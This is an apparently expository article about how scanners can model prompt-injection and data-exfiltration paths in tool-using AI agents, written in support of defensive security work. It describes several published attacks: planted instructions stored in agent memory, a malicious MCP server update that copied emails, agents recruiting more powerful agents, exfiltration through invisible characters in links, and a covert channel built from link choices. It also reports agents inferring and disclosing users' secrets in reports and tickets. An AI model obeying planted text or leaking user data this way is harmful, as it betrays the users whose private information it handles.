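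An agent may also save planted text that it refuses to obey. In tests described in IronCore Labs' *Prompt laundering*, OpenClaw recognised many malicious emails as attacks but copied or summarised parts of them in its daily memory files, which it later reads as its own notes. The text doesn't have to arrive through a tool. In April 2026, Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* showed that a picture uploaded by the user could make Claude store four false facts about that user.

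Memory is one of the easier gaps to close, because a scanner can treat it as a tool. MCPhound already does, and Ramsay Design lists a web-fetching server combined with a memory server among its attack patterns. The scanner needs to label the memory node as an untrusted source if any session that reads strangers' text can write to it, and as a private-data holder if any session can save something confidential to it.

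Suppose a user has one agent with fetch and another with read_file and send_mail, and both share a memory. If the graph has no node for the memory, neither agent gets a warning, because the first has no source of private data and the second has no untrusted source. Adding the node produces a warning for both. A web page can leave an instruction in the memory that the second agent follows, and the second agent can save a secret there that the first one leaks.

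The drawback of including memory in the graph is that it fills two roles by itself, so any agent with a memory and a sink gets a warning. If the host's display is also a sink, the agent needs no connected tools to get one. Oasis Security (2026) demonstrated this kind of theft in a default Claude chat with no integrations or MCP servers, using a hidden instruction in a link to Claude to take the user's past conversations. The instruction flaw had been fixed by the time of publication, but VPN Central's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data* reported that work on the other flaws continued. An ordinary tool graph of that chat would be empty, while one with nodes for memory and outbound access would warn about every default chat of this kind.

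Repeating the scan doesn't help detect stored instructions, because the list of tools stays the same. A session check can also miss them, as in the memory case that Cai and colleagues describe, unless the host saves its labels with the data.

### Tools and resources that change after the scan

The effect of a call can change over time, for example when someone makes a private repository public. A repeated scan can find that change only if it looks up the repository's visibility.

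A server update can also change what a call does. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, tested a call that asks GitHub's MCP server to create a repository and gives only its name. Version 1.4 made the repository private and version 1.3 made it public. If the operator goes back to the older version while the call is waiting for the user's approval, a call that would have created a private repository creates a public one. GitHub's tool description changed along with the behaviour, so a scanner could notice the difference. With the database server DBHub, the relevant description was the same in both versions tested, but in read-only mode the older version changed the database and the newer one blocked the change.

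*Same Name, Different Server* measured how often servers change using the public registry, the official list of MCP servers. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51.1 per cent had changed what they advertise, and 40.6 per cent had made at least one silent change, meaning that the description or destination changed but the identifiers didn't. 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so a scanner has to get those from the running server. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, found that clients didn't alert users when a tool's definition changed.

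Repeated scans have a cost that we can estimate. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry for 89 days and found that 11.9 per cent of entries changed within 30 days. For a user with ten servers chosen at random, the chance that at least one entry changes in a month is

1 − (1 − 0.119)¹⁰ ≈ 72%

Only 3.3 per cent of entries changed their description in that time, which lowers the chance to about 29 per cent. These are changes to registry entries, so the rate for tool definitions may differ. Bharti recommends rechecking an entry whenever its digital fingerprint changes, and occasionally rechecking every entry. Rechecking only the 5 per cent of servers that had changed most often in the past caught only about 20 per cent of the known servers whose descriptions then changed.

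A fingerprint of a tool's description doesn't cover changes in the tool's behaviour. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent the same test requests to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their answers even though the researchers had kept the version numbers constant. Their method stores a tool's answers when the user first approves it and compares later answers with them. This check could run alongside a scan, but it requires calling the tools and can't detect an action that leaves the answers unchanged.

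That limit matters for the best-known malicious update. Somebody published an MCP server under the name of Postmark, a company that sends email for other businesses, and it worked properly for 15 versions. According to Koi, the security company that found the problem, one line added in version 1.0.16 copied every email to an outside address. Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package.

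A scanner would have labelled its mail tool a sink both before and after the update, so the graph wouldn't have changed. The theft also needed no planted text, so removing every untrusted source wouldn't have stopped it. Staying on the old version would have prevented the theft until the user chose to upgrade. Someone has to read the code to find the added line.

### Other agents and people

A scan of one agent's tools is incomplete if that agent can get help from other agents. ServiceNow, which makes software for handling companies' internal requests, lets the agents in its Now Assist product discover one another. AppOmni, a security company, planted text that made a harmless-looking agent recruit more powerful ones, which read and changed records and sent their contents out by email. The Hacker News (2025) quotes AppOmni's Aaron Costello as saying this was expected behaviour under certain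 default settings and not a bug, so companies have to change the settings themselves.

The agents don't need information about each other. In *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), a central agent connects a database-querying agent to one that sends email, much as in the system Peters-Gill and colleagues built.

A scanner can represent theft that passes through several agents if it has every agent's tool list and adds an arrow wherever one agent can pass work to another. If all of a company's agents can recruit one another, they amount to one large agent with all of their tools, which will almost certainly get a warning. Restricting which agents may work together reduces the warnings and also makes the theft harder. The scanner can't represent paths through another company's agent, because it has no list of that agent's tools.

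A user can also complete an exfiltration path by clicking a link. In February 2024, a researcher found that a phishing email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. The data left when the user clicked the link. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its Q assistant by no longer displaying links.

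Labelling the user as a sink is more useful if the scanner does so only for hosts that display clickable links to arbitrary addresses, because the host can then remove the sink by changing its display. Nearly every host shows its user text and links, so a broader label would give nearly every agent a sink. Even with the narrower label, data can still leak when a user copies an address by hand or forwards a summary without reading it closely, and no scanner can remove those paths.

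Private data can leak through colleagues without an attacker. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) measured how much unnecessary private information agents put into different business systems. Support tickets contained the most, and handover notes and comments also contained much more than the original records. Agents tend to write a full account of what they have read, even though the next person needs only the status and the next step. A scanner could label ticket tools as sinks because other people read the tickets. That label would be right for a ticket system that customers can see, but it would cause needless warnings for a private one.

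### Secrets that no single tool holds

The labels so far each attach to a tool, a place or a piece of data, but some secrets appear only when an agent combines several pieces.

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar has a lunch at the same time. The contact list identifies the guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes a query about whether non-compete agreements are valid. With no planted instruction and no tool failure, the assistant concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and says so in the report, which goes to the employee's manager.

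Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 artificial tasks of this kind, in which the agent needs two to five tool results and no single result reveals the secret. Six models completed 98.0 per cent of the tasks on average, and disclosed the secret in 88.6 per cent. Every task contains a secret to reveal, so the disclosure rate doesn't show how often such leaks happen in ordinary work. Extra instructions in the prompt raised a combined score for completing the task and keeping the secret by only about 3.4 points out of 100. Training a model on examples of safer answers raised the score by 16.2 points on a separate test set.

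A scanner couldn't reliably label combinations of tools as private, because a calendar and a bank statement together reveal a secret only if they contain particular entries. The eight-tool agent also has 210 combinations of two to five tools to label (28 + 56 + 70 + 56). Labelling every tool private avoids the problem, but the labels then no longer separate private tools from the rest, and any agent with a source and a sink gets a warning.

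A session check that keeps a running label also fails here, because the label stays harmless if each item is harmless alone, even if the items are sensitive together. Someone has to judge the finished text, knowing who will read it.

### What the agent's choices reveal

An agent can also reveal something without writing it anywhere. *SPILLage* (2026) compares two shopping agents whose user has recently divorced. One mentions the divorce in the search box, where a filter on outgoing text could catch it. The other types only the product's name but then clicks a category for divorce parties, so the shop learns the same thing.

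Attackers can use such choices deliberately. In ZombieAgent, ChatGPT was no longer allowed to add data to a web address, so the attacker supplied a set of complete addresses and read the secret from the ones ChatGPT opened. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, described by Willison (2026), worked similarly. An agent's choice of one of *n* links can carry up to log₂ *n* bits, so choosing among 32 links can carry five bits, enough for one letter. Each request looks harmless because the address contains nothing private.

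A tool graph can represent these two thefts as long as the scanner labels any tool that requests outside pages as a sink, even if the tool can't build its own addresses. The shopping case is harder because the shop is a legitimate destination and the agent has to click on something there. To cover it, the scanner would have to label every tool that acts on an outside service as a sink. In the eight-tool agent, search_issues would become a sink if outsiders could see its queries, and would then form a dangerous pair with read_file.

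An observer can also infer private information from an agent's behaviour. According to *SPILLage*, finding this kind of leak means working out what an observer could infer. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes it as difficult to detect with content filters or information-flow controls, and cites earlier work that inferred private information from the sequence of sites an agent visited and from the size and timing of network messages. Someone who can watch the traffic doesn't need the agent to call a sink, so no label on a tool can represent that leak.
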